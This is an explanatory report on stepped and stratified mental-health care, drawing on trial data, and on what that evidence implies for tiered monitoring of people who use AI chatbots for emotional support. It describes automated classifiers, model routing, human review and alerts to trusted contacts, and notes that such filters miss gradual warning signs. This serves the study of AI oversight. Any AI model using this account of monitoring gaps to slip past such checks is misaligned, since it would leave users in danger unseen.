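# Matching oversight to user risk in AI support services: the evidence from stepped care

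## Stepped care, risk levels and AI support services: the basic ideas

Stepped care is a way of organising mental health treatment in which most people start with something light, such as a self-help course with a little guidance, and those who do not improve move up to a full course of therapy. Health services adopted it because they have far more patients than therapists. The companies that run AI chatbots now face a similar shortage. Very large numbers of people talk to chatbots about their distress, and some of them are in danger. The companies employ few people who could read these conversations and judge the risk, so someone has to decide which ones they read.

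The term "AI support service" covers any chatbot or similar system that people use for emotional, mental-health or crisis-related help, including general-purpose chatbots that were not built for it. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) cite estimates that companionship and emotional support make up between 2% and 24% of chatbot use, a range so wide that it mostly shows how unsettled the estimates are. They also note that general-purpose chatbots fall outside the rules for medical software because their makers do not market them as medical products.

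### How many conversations

The most widely quoted figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates how many users and messages show signs of three kinds of trouble in a given week.

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users a week, out of 900 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.35 million |
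| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 630,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.35 million |

The rows overlap, since one person can show more than one sign. In the first row, the user figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. OpenAI warned that such conversations are hard to detect and that its estimates might change significantly.

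The last column uses a later count of weekly users, "more than 900 million", from OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) made the same calculation for suicidal planning. The calculation assumes that the share has not changed since October 2025, which may be wrong, but journalists have had little other data to use. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), published in September, still relied on the 2025 data.

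If reviewers spent ten minutes on each of the 1.35 million people in the first row, they would need 225,000 hours a week, or about 6,400 people working 35 hours each. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing material among millions of messages. A small clinical service might be able to have a person review every AI output, which is called human-in-the-loop oversight. A service of ChatGPT's size can at most have people review flagged and sampled conversations and adjust the system, which is called human-on-the-loop oversight.

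### Stepped care

Bower and Gilbody (2005), in *Stepped care in psychological therapies*, define stepped care by two features. First, the recommended treatment should be the least restrictive one available that is still likely to bring a significant gain in health. "Least restrictive" can refer to cost and inconvenience for the patient, but in public health systems it usually means using the least specialist therapist time. Second, the system corrects itself, because staff systematically monitor results and change the treatment when it is not working. Bower and Gilbody warn that without this correction, a policy of low-intensity treatment could do more harm than good.

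They think there are probably four steps that really differ in intensity:

- self-help alone, with no therapist time beyond the assessment
- guided self-help or group therapy, with one to two hours of therapist time per patient
- brief individual therapy, with about six hours
- longer individual therapy, with about sixteen hours

Services commonly monitor results with two short questionnaires. On the PHQ-9 (Patient Health Questionnaire), people rate how often nine symptoms of depression have troubled them over the past two weeks. Each answer scores 0 to 3, so totals run from 0 to 27, and 10 is the usual threshold for depression that merits treatment. The GAD-7 (Generalised Anxiety Disorder scale) covers anxiety in the same way, with seven questions and a maximum score of 21. NHS Talking Therapies, the public service that provides stepped care across England, uses a GAD-7 threshold of 8.

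Scores vary from week to week even when a person's condition hasn't changed. The English service therefore counts a *reliable improvement* only when the PHQ-9 falls by at least 6 points or the GAD-7 by at least 4, with no comparable worsening on the other. For a *reliable recovery*, the person must also have started at or above the threshold on at least one questionnaire and finished below it on both. Someone whose PHQ-9 score falls from 24 to 15 has improved reliably but still scores above the threshold for depression. A fall from 11 to 9 crosses that threshold, but the change is small enough that it could be noise.

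Ruth, an invented patient, scores 14 on the PHQ-9 and 9 on the GAD-7. Her service starts her on guided self-help, which consists of a workbook based on cognitive behavioural therapy and a short weekly call from a practitioner. The service has a step-up rule, a stated criterion for moving someone to a more intensive level. Anyone who still scores 10 or more on the PHQ-9 after six weeks, and has not improved reliably, moves up. At week six Ruth scores 13, so she moves to sixteen hours of individual therapy. She finishes with 6 on the PHQ-9 and 5 on the GAD-7, which counts as a reliable recovery.

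The rule could have been wrong about her. Two more weeks with the workbook might have been enough, in which case the service spent sixteen hours unnecessarily. A laxer rule would more often have made the opposite mistake of leaving people on a treatment that wasn't helping them. Bower and Gilbody treat this as a trade-off that depends on what each step costs. They see an advantage in simple threshold scores, which are cheap and easy to standardise, and note that clinicians' judgement is sometimes less valid than a rule.

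The therapist time saved by stepped care depends on how many patients move up. If the low step takes L hours per patient, the high step takes H hours, and a share p of patients go on to the high step, the average is L + pH hours per patient. This is less than giving everyone the high step only if p is below 1 − L/H. When the low step takes two hours and the high step sixteen, the limit is 87.5%. If 40 of 100 patients step up, the service uses 840 hours instead of 1,600. If 90 do, it uses 1,640 hours and also delays full treatment for those 90 people. This calculation leaves out costs that fall elsewhere, such as extra visits to a family doctor, and Bower and Gilbody caution that a service can look efficient simply by shifting costs in that way.

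### Stratified care

In stratified care, an assessor uses what is known at entry to place each person in low- or high-intensity treatment. Ruth might have gone straight to individual therapy and saved six weeks if her assessor had learned that she had been depressed three times before and had already tried a workbook. She might also have taken a place from someone who needed it more. Unlike a stepped service, which can wait to see how a person responds, a stratified service needs a good prediction on the first day.

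Real services mix the two forms. Bower and Gilbody's account lets people skip the low step if staff can accurately predict that it will not help them. Jeitani, Fahey and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of stepped care for mental health disorders*, call the two forms "progressive" and "stratified" stepped care and note that researchers often don't say which they mean. This affects how to read their pooled result, which favours stepped care for depression but combines both forms.

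Bower and Gilbody think starting on a low step works best for conditions where time on too low a step does no lasting damage. They give eating disorders as an example, where it suits bulimia and binge eating far better than anorexia. This matters even more for a person who may be suicidal, for whom six weeks of waiting to see could be fatal.

### Flags, false alarms and rare events

Any system that picks people out for closer attention makes two kinds of error, and four terms describe them. *Sensitivity* is the share of people truly at risk whom a test flags. *Specificity* is the share of people not at risk whom it leaves unflagged. The *base rate* is how common the condition or event is in the whole group being tested. *Positive predictive value* is the share of flagged people who are truly at risk, and it follows from the other three:

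positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

Suppose a test has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, and a service runs it on a million users, of whom 0.15%, or 1,500, are at risk. The test flags 1,350 of them, along with 1% of the other 998,500, which is 9,985 people. Only about 12% of the flags are correct. In a clinic where one patient in ten is at risk, about 91% of the same test's flags would be correct. The large service would benefit most from higher specificity. At 99.9%, about 57% of its flags would be correct.

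OpenAI describes the same problem using the machine learning terms "precision" (positive predictive value) and "recall" (sensitivity). The company accepts some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases. How many it can accept depends on what happens after a flag. A mistaken flag does the user very little harm if it brings up a helpline number, but it may do a great deal if it brings a police officer to the door.

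### What a service can vary

Oversight intensity means how closely a service checks a user's conversations, which software or people do the checking, how quickly they do it, and what power they have to intervene. A tier is one of several set levels of oversight, and escalation is a move to a higher tier.

Automated checks are the cheapest and can cover everyone. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), reasoning models and blocklists among the company's tools. Dohnány and colleagues argue that filters like these catch open talk of suicide but are fairly insensitive to gradual warning signs, such as a false belief that grows over many exchanges. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a partial solution, in which the system keeps short notes on earlier signs of risk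 for a limited time and uses them in later conversations.

Model routing means passing a sensitive message to a different AI model that should handle it with more care. OpenAI announced this in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025). Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement that the switch is temporary and happens message by message (reproduced in Willison, 2025). A tier can therefore apply to a single message, and the user may be back on the ordinary model a minute later.

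Human review adds judgement and costs the most. At OpenAI, reviewers look at a flagged exchange with the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time, then dismiss it, act on it or pass it to others for closer investigation.

A service can also contact a third party. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an opt-in scheme in which an adult names a friend or relative whom the company may alert. A human reviewer always looks at the case first, and the company aims to complete this review in under an hour. The company notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible threat to other people, but it said in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that it did not refer self-harm cases to them. An alert to a friend or relative is not a handoff, which means transferring the person to a human helper or service.

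The last measure is suspending access. OpenAI bans people who use its tools to plan violence. Banning someone in despair would remove a source of support at a bad moment, so it is hard to see suspension as simply the highest level of stepped care.

### Need, danger and failure to improve

The term "high-risk users" is ambiguous because a risk tier can track at least three different things. One is severity of need, meaning how ill or distressed a person is now, which the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 roughly measure. Another is predicted danger, the chance that the person will come to serious harm or cause it. The third is failure to improve, which takes more than one measurement to detect. Clinicians who track progress call a patient "not on track" when the patient's symptoms are markedly worse than those of similar patients at the same point in treatment.

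These can differ in ordinary cases. A man who scores 22 on the PHQ-9 needs substantial treatment but may have no thought of suicide. A woman with mild symptoms may lose her job and her marriage in one week, be in danger by the end of it, and need somebody with her soon. Ruth, at week six, was moderately depressed and in no particular danger, but her treatment was not working and she needed a different one. The questionnaires blur the distinction a little, because the PHQ-9 is a measure of need but its ninth question asks about thoughts of death or self-harm, which are a sign of danger.

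Stepped care moves people to more intensive treatment mainly when they fail to improve. OpenAI counts signs of the most immediate danger, such as explicit talk of suicidal intent. Without repeated questionnaires, a chatbot has no comparable way to track whether a user is improving. An AI service that adopts the step-up rule would therefore have to collect such measurements or apply the rule to something it was not designed for.

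A second difference is that a step in stepped care sets the amount of treatment, while an AI tier mostly sets the amount of monitoring. When Ruth moved up, she got sixteen hours with a therapist, which could help her directly. A chatbot user who moves up a tier may only get someone reading their conversations, and whether that helps depends on what the reader can do next. A needless step up in a clinic uses up a therapist's time, but a needless step up in monitoring also reduces the user's privacy, perhaps without the user knowing. Good results for stepped care are therefore only indirect evidence for tiered monitoring.

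There are five competing positions on how to match care or oversight to the person. The first three come from clinical care and the last two concern AI services. Some of them are compatible. For example, someone can favour moving people to more intensive care when treatment fails and still reject predictions of suicide.

- Services should start most people low and step them up if they do not improve, because this makes scarce therapist time go furthest.
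- Services should assign people by predicted need at the start, because some are unlikely to do well with light treatment and should not have to fail at it first.
- Clinicians should not sort people by suicide risk, because the predictions are too poor to decide who gets help.
- AI support services should monitor in tiers, with automated checks for everyone and human attention for the conversations that seem most worrying.
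- AI support services should give every user the same oversight, because a system that sorts people will put some of those in danger in the tier that nobody is reading.

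## The case for starting low and stepping people up

Stepped care lets a service treat more people with the same number of therapist hours. With 1,000 hours, a service can give 62 people the full sixteen hours of therapy. If it starts everyone low and four in ten move up, as in the earlier example, it can treat 119. If it gave everyone the full therapy instead, the additional 57 people would have to wait or go without.

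Starting low works only if low-intensity treatment is enough for a good share of patients, and supporters think it is. Some people would have got better anyway, and others need only a workbook and a weekly call. An assessor can't reliably identify these people on the first day, but can soon see from regular scores who isn't improving. A patient who starts at the wrong level therefore loses some weeks, whereas in a stratified service a wrong decision at entry can last for the whole course of treatment.

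### How NHS Talking Therapies applies it

England's service has worked on this principle since 2008. *Blending low- and high-intensity cognitive–behavioural therapy in NHS Talking Therapies* (Thew, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual route. A psychological wellbeing practitioner, trained in assessment and brief treatments, gives five to eight sessions of guided self-help. If that isn't enough, the patient moves to a high-intensity therapist for a course that may last 12 to 20 sessions. The move normally means a new therapist and often another wait.

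Under NHS England's *NHS talking therapies manual* (2018, updated March 2024), clinicians should generally offer the least intrusive treatment first, but only where there is evidence that it works for the patient's condition. People with more severe depression, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) or social anxiety disorder go straight to high-intensity therapy. The English system is therefore already partly stratified by diagnosis and severity.

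For everyone else, clinicians rely on questionnaire scores to correct the level of care. Patients fill in the questionnaires at every session, and clinicians review the scores with a supervisor at scheduled points, when they can move the patient up or down a step or out of the service. Anyone who has not responded to low-intensity treatment and still scores above the clinical threshold should get at least one full course of high-intensity therapy in the same episode of care. Ruth, the invented patient who still scored 13 on the PHQ-9 after six weeks, would qualify.

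Measuring at every session also makes the service's results more believable. Most therapy services used to collect scores only at the start and end of treatment, so they had no final score for patients who left early. Those patients had usually done less well, so services overestimated their success. NHS Talking Therapies now has outcome data on 98.5% of the people it treats.

The average improvement is large. Jeitani and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of routine data from the English service, in which depression scores improved by 0.87 standard deviations (a measure called *d*) between the start and end of treatment, and anxiety scores by 0.88. If PHQ-9 scores have a standard deviation of 5, a *d* of 0.87 is a little over 4 points. But there was no comparison group, so we can't tell from these figures how much stepped care adds. People tend to seek help when they feel at their worst, and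 some would have improved without treatment.

### Stepped care against usual care

Most trials compare stepped care with usual care, which is whatever patients would ordinarily get, whether that is visits to a family doctor, medication, a referral, or nothing. Jeitani and colleagues' umbrella review is the broadest summary of these trials. They searched for meta-analyses published up to August 2023, found ten systematic reviews, and re-analysed the depression results from the underlying trials. The meta-analyses drew on 38 papers in all.

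| Outcome | Trials | Stepped care against usual care (95% interval) | I² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression, response at 3–6 months | 14 | ratio 1.52 (1.30 to 1.78) | 74% |
| Depression, response at 9–12 months | 13 | ratio 1.47 (1.23 to 1.77) | 80% |
| Depression, remission at 4–6 months | 14 | ratio 1.57 (1.30 to 1.90) | 79% |
| Depression, remission at 12 months | 13 | ratio 1.60 (1.23 to 2.07) | 94% |
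| Prevention, new cases of anxiety or depression | 3 | odds ratio 0.75 (0.41 to 1.38) | 45% |
| Prevention, PTSD symptoms | 5 | *d* −0.24 (−0.52 to 0.04) | 71% |

In nearly all of these trials, *response* means a patient's depression score fell by at least half. *Remission* means the patient ended with no symptoms or a score below the clinical cut-off. A ratio of 1.52 means response was 52% more common under stepped care.

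In the review by Rivero-Santana and colleagues, which supplied most of the depression trials, 46.6% of stepped care patients had responded at six months, compared with 30.2% under usual care. Remission rates were 38.3% and 25.0%. That is roughly one extra response for every six people treated and one extra remission for every seven or eight. This is a worthwhile gain, although more than half of the stepped care patients had not responded.

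The last column of the table shows how much the trpials' results vary. I² estimates the share of the variation between trials that comes from real differences rather than chance, and 94% is close to the maximum. Jeitani and colleagues point out that 13 of the 14 earlier response results favoured stepped care, as did 12 of the 13 later ones, so the results differ mostly in the size of the benefit. Rivero-Santana and colleagues traced all of the variation in their six-month response result to two trials. Without those two, the ratio fell from 1.47 to 1.36, with a much narrower interval of 1.25 to 1.48. The lower figure seems safer for planning.

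The benefit was larger in trials whose patients were more severely depressed at the start, with a remission ratio of 1.90. This fits poorly with the idea that low-intensity treatment produces the benefit, because such treatment is supposed to suit milder cases. Sicker patients may gain more from organised care of any kind, or the higher steps and the medication may matter more than the self-help.

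The prevention trials enrolled people with mild symptoms or a high risk of illness. They did not show that stepped care keeps such people well, but their results are too imprecise to rule it out. The odds ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.41 to 1.38, a range that includes both a large benefit and some harm. The trials are still relevant to AI support services because many users of these services are distressed but have no diagnosis.

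Two of the reviews behind the umbrella review had already given reasons for caution. Van Straten, Hill and colleagues (2014), in *Stepped care treatment delivery for depression*, pooled ten trials with 4,580 patients and found a difference of 0.34 standard deviations at six months, or about 1.7 points on the PHQ-9 by the conversion above. Every comparison was with usual care. They concluded that there was "only limited evidence" for making stepped care the dominant way to organise treatment, and asked for comparisons with high-intensity therapy alone and with care matched to the patient at entry. (Researchers have since run a head-to-head trial against stratified care.)

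*The Efficacy and Cost-Effectiveness of Stepped Care Prevention and Treatment* (Ho, Yeung and colleagues, 2016) used a stricter definition of stepped care. It included only trials in which self-help was the first treatment, which is the form supporters usually have in mind. Four treatment trials qualified, with 488 participants in total. Stepped care reduced anxiety more than usual care did, by 0.29 standard deviations, but did not differ significantly from it for depression. With so few participants, the trials could easily have missed an effect. Still, the good results for depression come largely from trials that defined stepped care more loosely.

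### Stepped care against full therapy

Supporters claim that a service can start people on low-intensity support without leaving them worse off than if they had gone straight to a therapist. Testing this requires a comparison group that gets full therapy from the first week, so it isn't enough to show that stepped care beats usual care.

Mohr, Lattie and colleagues (2019) ran such a trial in the United States, reported in *A randomized noninferiority trial evaluating remotely-delivered stepped care for depression*. They randomly assigned 312 adults with major depression to stepped care or to weekly telephone therapy sessions of 45 to 50 minutes. The stepped group began with an online course in cognitive behavioural therapy, supported by a weekly call of 10 to 15 minutes and a few messages. Treatment lasted up to 20 weeks in both groups and stopped early for anyone in full remission.

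The threshold for stepping up fell over time. Patients moved to telephone therapy if their PHQ-9 score was at least 17 in weeks 4 to 8, 13 in weeks 9 to 13, or 9 after that. The researchers took these cut-offs from earlier work on which scores predict that a patient will not respond. Only 36 people, or 23% of the stepped group, moved up.

The main analysis covered the 134 stepped care patients and 136 telephone therapy patients who had at least one later assessment. Interviewers rated patients' depression without knowing which treatment each patient was getting. Scores fell by about 7 points on a 27-point scale in both groups, and the groups differed by 0.03 standard deviations at the end of treatment. Therapists spent an average of 5.26 hours on each stepped care patient and 10.16 on each telephone therapy patient, so stepped care saved about $364 per patient. At those rates, 1,000 therapist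 hours would treat 190 people with stepped care or 98 with telephone therapy.

Mohr and colleagues call this result non-inferior. To show non-inferiority, researchers decide before the trial how much worse the cheaper treatment could be and still count as good enough, then check that the whole confidence interval for the difference stays within that margin. Here the margin was 0.33 standard deviations, which is 40% of the average effect of cognitive behavioural therapy in an earlier meta-analysis (0.82). The interval stayed within it, running from 0.18 in favour of stepped care to 0.24 against it. A finding of "no significant difference" in an ordinary trial does not support this conclusion, because a small trial will often miss a difference that matters.

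The data do not exclude a deficit of 0.24 for stepped care, which would be almost a third of the usual benefit of therapy. Because nobody in the trial went untreated, the researchers also couldn't tell how much of the improvement would have happened anyway. Both groups were probably more motivated than ordinary patients, and the trial excluded anyone at imminent risk of suicide. Patients in the stepped group kept the same therapist when they moved up, and only one of the 36 dropped out at that point. More may drop out in a service where moving up means starting again with a new therapist. Stepped care patients were also less satisfied, with an average rating of 57.4 out of 72, against 62.3 in the other group.

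A more basic doubt is whether stepping people up made a difference. More than three-quarters of the stepped group never had telephone therapy, so the trial largely compared coached online therapy with telephone therapy. Mohr and colleagues acknowledge that the online course alone might have done as well as stepped care. They think this unlikely, since people often drop out of online therapy and nearly a quarter of their patients needed to move up, but their design can't rule it out.

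Trials with children show how much conclusions about stepped care depend on what it is compared with. March, Spence and colleagues (2025) describe one of their earlier trials in *Integrating Videoconferencing Therapist Guidance Into Stepped Care Internet-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*. Children with anxiety disorders began an online course alone and got weekly emails from a therapist only if they had not improved by the halfway point. The comparison group got the emails from the start. Stepped care was non-inferior, and nine months after treatment began, 77% of the children in each group no longer had their main anxiety disorder.

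In the 2025 trial, the same team replaced the emails with video calls. They enrolled 137 children and adolescents aged 7 to 17, and those in the comparison group spoke to a therapist after each of ten sessions. The researchers could not establish non-inferiority. At nine months, 41% of the stepped group were free of their main diagnosis, against 69% of the group with a therapist throughout. More children had left the stepped group (28 of 66, against 20 of 71), but the gap remained among those who stayed, with 68% free of their main diagnosis against 88%. Average severity ratings did not differ substantially between the groups, so the trial doesn't prove that stepping was worse. Still, a stepped service seems to match full treatment more easily when that treatment offers weekly emails rather than regular video calls.

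The meta-analysis *Effectiveness of Stepped Care Psychological Interventions in Children and Adolescents* found no significant advantage for stepped care over control conditions. The average difference was 0.09 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.13 to 0.31. Because some control groups received intensive treatment, similar results at lower cost are roughly what supporters would hope for, and the interval makes a large disadvantage unlikely. But most of these studies began with a fairly intensive first step, so they provide little evidence about starting children on self-help.

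A larger trial with adults is planned, which would be several times the size of Mohr and colleagues' trial. *Effectiveness of Guided Self-Help* (Helminen, Mikkonen and colleagues, 2025) outlines this trial, called FLT-Step, which aims to recruit 948 people with depression and 948 with anxiety in Finland's public health service. It will compare guided self-help, followed by face-to-face therapy for people who don't respond, with internet therapy and with face-to-face therapy from the start.

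### Whether it saves money

Whether stepped care saves money depends on what a service was doing before. In Mohr and colleagues' study, stepped care took half as much therapist time as a full course of therapy. They left out the cost of software, supervision and other medical care, but there is little doubt that stepped care cost less.

Usual care is often cheap because patients get so little of it, so replacing it with stepped care can raise spending. Jeitani and colleagues report a trial across 43 primary care practices in which stepped care for anxiety cost €1,854 per patient in direct health care, compared with €1,503 for usual care. The extra cost was €6,965 for each quality-adjusted life year gained (equal to one year in full health), which is good value by the standards of rich countries. When the researchers also counted the work patients were able to do, stepped care was cheaper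 overall.

For prevention, Ho and colleagues found two cost studies, both of older people. Stepped care was not cost-effective in one, but in the other it halved new cases of depression and anxiety, at €4,367 for each extra year free of them. None of the four treatment trials in their review had examined cost-effectiveness. Such evidence is also scarce in cancer care. In *Stepped-care models for cancer symptom management*, Abdalla, Singh and colleagues (2025) reviewed 22 studies and found cost-effectiveness results in only four.

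### The package and the rule

Patients in stepped care trials usually get much more than a rule for when to step up treatment. Researchers screen for people whose depression might otherwise have gone unnoticed and offer them an evidence-based treatment. Patients also get regular phone calls and fill in questionnaires that track their symptoms. In many trials, a case manager also coordinates their care and checks on their medication. Patients under usual care may get none of this, so if the stepped care group does better, any of these elements could be the reason.

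Pooled results can't show that any particular rule for moving people up is a good one, because the trials defined stepped care differently. Van Straten and colleagues included trials in which the treatments did not increase in intensity, so switching from one therapy to another could count as a step. They also found that the trials differed greatly in the number of steps, the staff who delivered them and the criteria for moving up. In Ho and colleagues' four treatment trials, one team moved patients up if an anxiety score stayed above 11 or had fallen by less than half, while another combined cut-offs on three different questionnaires.

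*Incorporating a Stepped Care Approach Into Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression* (Jagayat, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) came closer to isolating the effect of stepping up care. Everyone in the Canadian trial took the same 13-week online course and got written feedback each week. In one group, staff could also add messages, phone calls, video calls or an appointment with a psychiatrist for patients who got worse, stopped engaging or made no progress. They stepped up 20 of the 28 patients in that group, mostly to a weekly phone call. Depression fell in both groups, with no significant difference between them.

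This is weak evidence against stepping, because the trial had only 56 participants. The researchers had calculated their sample size to detect improvement over time within one group, which takes far fewer people than detecting a difference between two groups. They would have needed about 136 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.34 standard deviations, the size of van Straten and colleagues' result. Only 24 participants finished the course, and some questionnaire scores were missing. The trial could easily have missed a benefit of typical size.

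Roos, Witteveen and colleagues (2026) report a much clearer benefit in *Effectiveness of a scalable, remotely delivered stepped-care intervention for psychological distress*, but their trial provides almost no evidence about the rule for stepping people up. They enrolled 218 Polish migrant workers in the Netherlands. The stepped group had a five-week online self-help course with optional support from a trained volunteer, then five hour-long video sessions if they were still distressed. Two months after treatment, their symptoms of depression and anxiety were 0.57 standard deviations lower than those of the usual care group.

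The difference was already 0.56 after the self-help course, before anyone had moved up. Yet 85 of the 95 people assessed at that point still qualified for the video sessions, because the threshold for moving up was the same low score required to enter the trial. As a result, nearly everyone was offered both treatments. The second step may have helped people keep their gains, but the trial had no group that stopped after the first step to compare them with.

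In England, Thew and colleagues tested a more flexible form of stepped care. Ten therapists trained in both low- and high-intensity methods treated 43 patients, switching between the methods as they saw fit and usually starting with the low-intensity ones. The researchers compared these patients with matched patients who had gone through the ordinary low-intensity step and then the high-intensity one. Flexible treatment took about 11 sessions instead of 15 or 16, and 148 days instead of 269. The reliable recovery rate was 54.1% with flexible treatment and 44.7% with the ordinary steps, a difference that could be due to chance.

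The comparison was not randomised, and it leaves out everyone who recovered on the low step without needing a second therapist, the group that accounts for most of stepped care's savings. It still suggests that a formal step wastes some time for people who will need both levels. A good therapist who watches progress closely may not need a fixed rule.

Starting low also relies on later steps to correct mistakes, so it matters how people do after a first step fails. *CBT and pharmacotherapy after nonresponse for anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorders in youth*, a meta-analysis of second treatments for young people, reports a remission rate of 35% in studies with a stepped care design. Some patients therefore recovered after their first treatment failed, but the figure doesn't show how many would have recovered with more time on that treatment.

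A better way to test stepping people up is to randomise them after the rule has selected them for it. March and colleagues describe work by Forsell and colleagues, who used an algorithm in week 4 of internet therapy to find patients likely to do badly. Those who then got an adapted treatment did better than those who carried on as before. *Stepped care, stepped care “lite” & matching intervention components*, a review of services for students, describes a similar trial that randomly assigned high-risk drinkers to a second step or to assessment only.

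Such trials can show that extra help works for the people a rule selects, but not that the rule selects the right people, because the same help might have done just as much for everyone else. To test this, researchers would also have to offer the help to a random half of the patients the rule doesn't select and see whether they benefit less. None of the trials described here did that.

The evidence therefore supports organised care that includes steps much more strongly than it supports any particular step-up rule. This matters for an AI support service because it could easily copy a threshold but would find it much harder to supply the therapists, case managers and weekly phone calls.

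## The case for assigning people by predicted need at the start

In stepped care, staff learn that light treatment isn't enough for someone only after it has failed. Supporters of stratified care think many of these failures are predictable. Ruth, the invented patient, lost six weeks to a workbook that didn't help, and someone more easily discouraged might have decided that therapy was useless and left.

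*Using Staged Care to Provide “Right Care First Time”* makes the argument more fully, citing evidence that services move few people up to more intensive treatment, and that patients on low-intensity treatment are more likely to drop out or to seek help from several services. It proposes combining severity, duration, daily functioning and response to earlier treatment into one index at entry, so that someone with a history of failed treatment doesn't have to go through another failure.

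English data support the point about wasted time better than the point about dropping out. *The Leeds Risk Index* (Delgadillo, Appleby and colleagues, 2020) compared 157 patients whose therapists used a risk score to choose their treatment with 125 similar patients in ordinary stepped care. About 45% of each group reached remission, but treatment took an average of 21 weeks with the score instead of 28, because fewer people went through both levels of treatment (8%, against 21.6%). Dropout rates were similar. High-risk patients seemed to do better with the score (38.9% in remission, against 18.8%), but they made up only about 15% of the sample, and the difference could be due to chance.

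### How the algorithm works

The best-known system of this kind is an app called StratCare. Delgadillo, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Case complexity as a guide for psychological treatment selection*, built the underlying model from the records of 1,512 patients in northern England. It works as follows:

1. A clinician interviews the patient by telephone for about 40 minutes and enters the answers in the app. The algorithm uses questionnaire scores for depression, anxiety, personality traits and difficulty with work and social life, along with employment status and ethnicity. The 2017 model also used age.
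2. The algorithm estimates the patient's chance of remission, which here means a reliable improvement that ends below the clinical threshold. The 2017 model has separate indices for depression and anxiety.
3. If the outlook is poor on both indices, the algorithm classes the patient as "complex". Everyone else is "standard".
4. The app recommends high-intensity treatment for complex cases and low-intensity treatment for standard cases, who can still move up later. A separate rule sends people with conditions such as PTSD to high-intensity treatment whatever their predicted outlook.
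5. The clinician and patient discuss the recommendation and decide together.

The researchers set the weights using the lasso, a method that shrinks every weight towards zero and drops inputs that add little to the prediction. They fitted the model on half of the records and checked it on the other half. Given one patient who recovered from depression and one who didn't, the model would rank them correctly about 64% of the time, compared with 70% for anxiety. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so these predictions are modest.

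Clinicians' choices in that service matched the algorithm's 65.6% of the time. The algorithm classed 28.6% of patients as complex, so sending everyone to low-intensity treatment would have matched it 71.4% of the time. The clinicians were clearly not sorting people by the algorithm's prognosis, though this doesn't prove that they were wrong.

The 2017 records also suggested that sorting patients this way could help. Complex patients were about 16 percentage points more likely to recover from depression if they went straight to high-intensity treatment than if they had low-intensity treatment first. Standard patients showed no significant difference. But clinicians had chosen which treatment each patient received, and the statistical adjustment could correct only for recorded differences between patients.

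### The trial

*Stratified Care vs Stepped Care for Depression* (Delgadillo, Ali and colleagues, 2021) reports a later randomised trial in four services in northern England. The researchers randomised 30 clinicians instead of patients, so that no clinician would use both methods. Fifteen got the app's recommendations. The other fifteen entered the same data but got no recommendation and followed the usual stepped care guidelines. The clinicians assessed 951 eligible patients, and other staff treated them.

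| Outcome | Stratified care | Stepped care | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression remission, all patients | 264 of 505 (52.3%) | 134 of 297 (45.1%) | 1.40 (1.04 to 1.87) |
| Depression remission, standard cases | 201 of 345 (58.3%) | 112 of 232 (48.3%) | 1.50 (1.07 to 2.09) |
| Depression remission, complex cases | 63 of 160 (39.4%) | 22 of 65 (33.8%) | 1.28 (0.70 to 2.35) |
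| Anxiety remission, all patients | 266 of 538 (49.4%) | 151 of 327 (46.2%) | 1.19 (0.90 to 1.57) |
| Reliable recovery, all patients | 276 of 573 (48.2%) | 152 of 348 (43.7%) | 1.33 (1.01 to 1.75) |

For depression, the main outcome, stratified care produced one extra remission for every 14 people treated. Anxiety outcomes did not differ significantly. Dropout was almost identical in the two groups, at just under 31%, even though people in the stratified group were more than twice as likely to start on high-intensity treatment. If failing at a low step drove many people away, the stepped group should have had more dropouts.

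However, the trial counted only people who attended at least one treatment session. High-intensity therapy had longer waiting lists, so the stratified group may have lost more people before treatment began.

The result is also less secure than it looks in the table. Clinicians knew which group they were in when they recruited patients, and the stratified group was larger (583 patients, against 368) and more depressed at the start, by 1.5 points on the PHQ-9. Delgadillo and colleagues adjusted for the starting score and attributed the extra patients to quicker assessments. The main analysis treats patients of the same clinician as independent because a test found no significant differences between clinicians, but with only 30 clinicians, that test could easily have missed some. The p-value was 0.03, so a more cautious analysis might not have found a significant result.

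Stratified care cost about £104.50 more per patient. Psychiatric News (2021) gives the totals as about $332 for stratified care and $196 for stepped care, an increase of roughly 70%. Delgadillo and colleagues call the increase modest, and it may be if a health service can find the money. But on a fixed budget, stratified care would treat fewer people. With $100,000, a service could treat about 510 people with stepped care or 301 with stratified care. At the trial's remission rates for depression, that would mean about 230 remissions with stepped care and 158 with stratified care. Stratified care would lead to more recoveries overall only if more than a third of the 209 people it couldn't treat recovered anyway. This rough calculation ignores later relapses and later treatment, but it shows why services with long queues might still prefer to start people on low-intensity treatment.

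### Why the standard cases gained

The only significant gain was among standard cases, even though the algorithm is supposed to help complex cases by sparing them a treatment that is likely to fail. For standard cases, it recommends the same low-intensity treatment that stepped care usually starts with.

Part of the explanation is that many standard cases didn't start on low-intensity treatment. In the stratified group, 286 people started on high-intensity treatment, but only 160 were complex cases. So at least 126 standard cases (30%) must have started high, either because of their diagnosis or because they and the clinician chose it. In the stepped group, at most 79 of the 303 standard cases (26%) started high. The real gap is probably wider, since both figures would be exact only if every complex case in the stratified group started high and none in the stepped group did.

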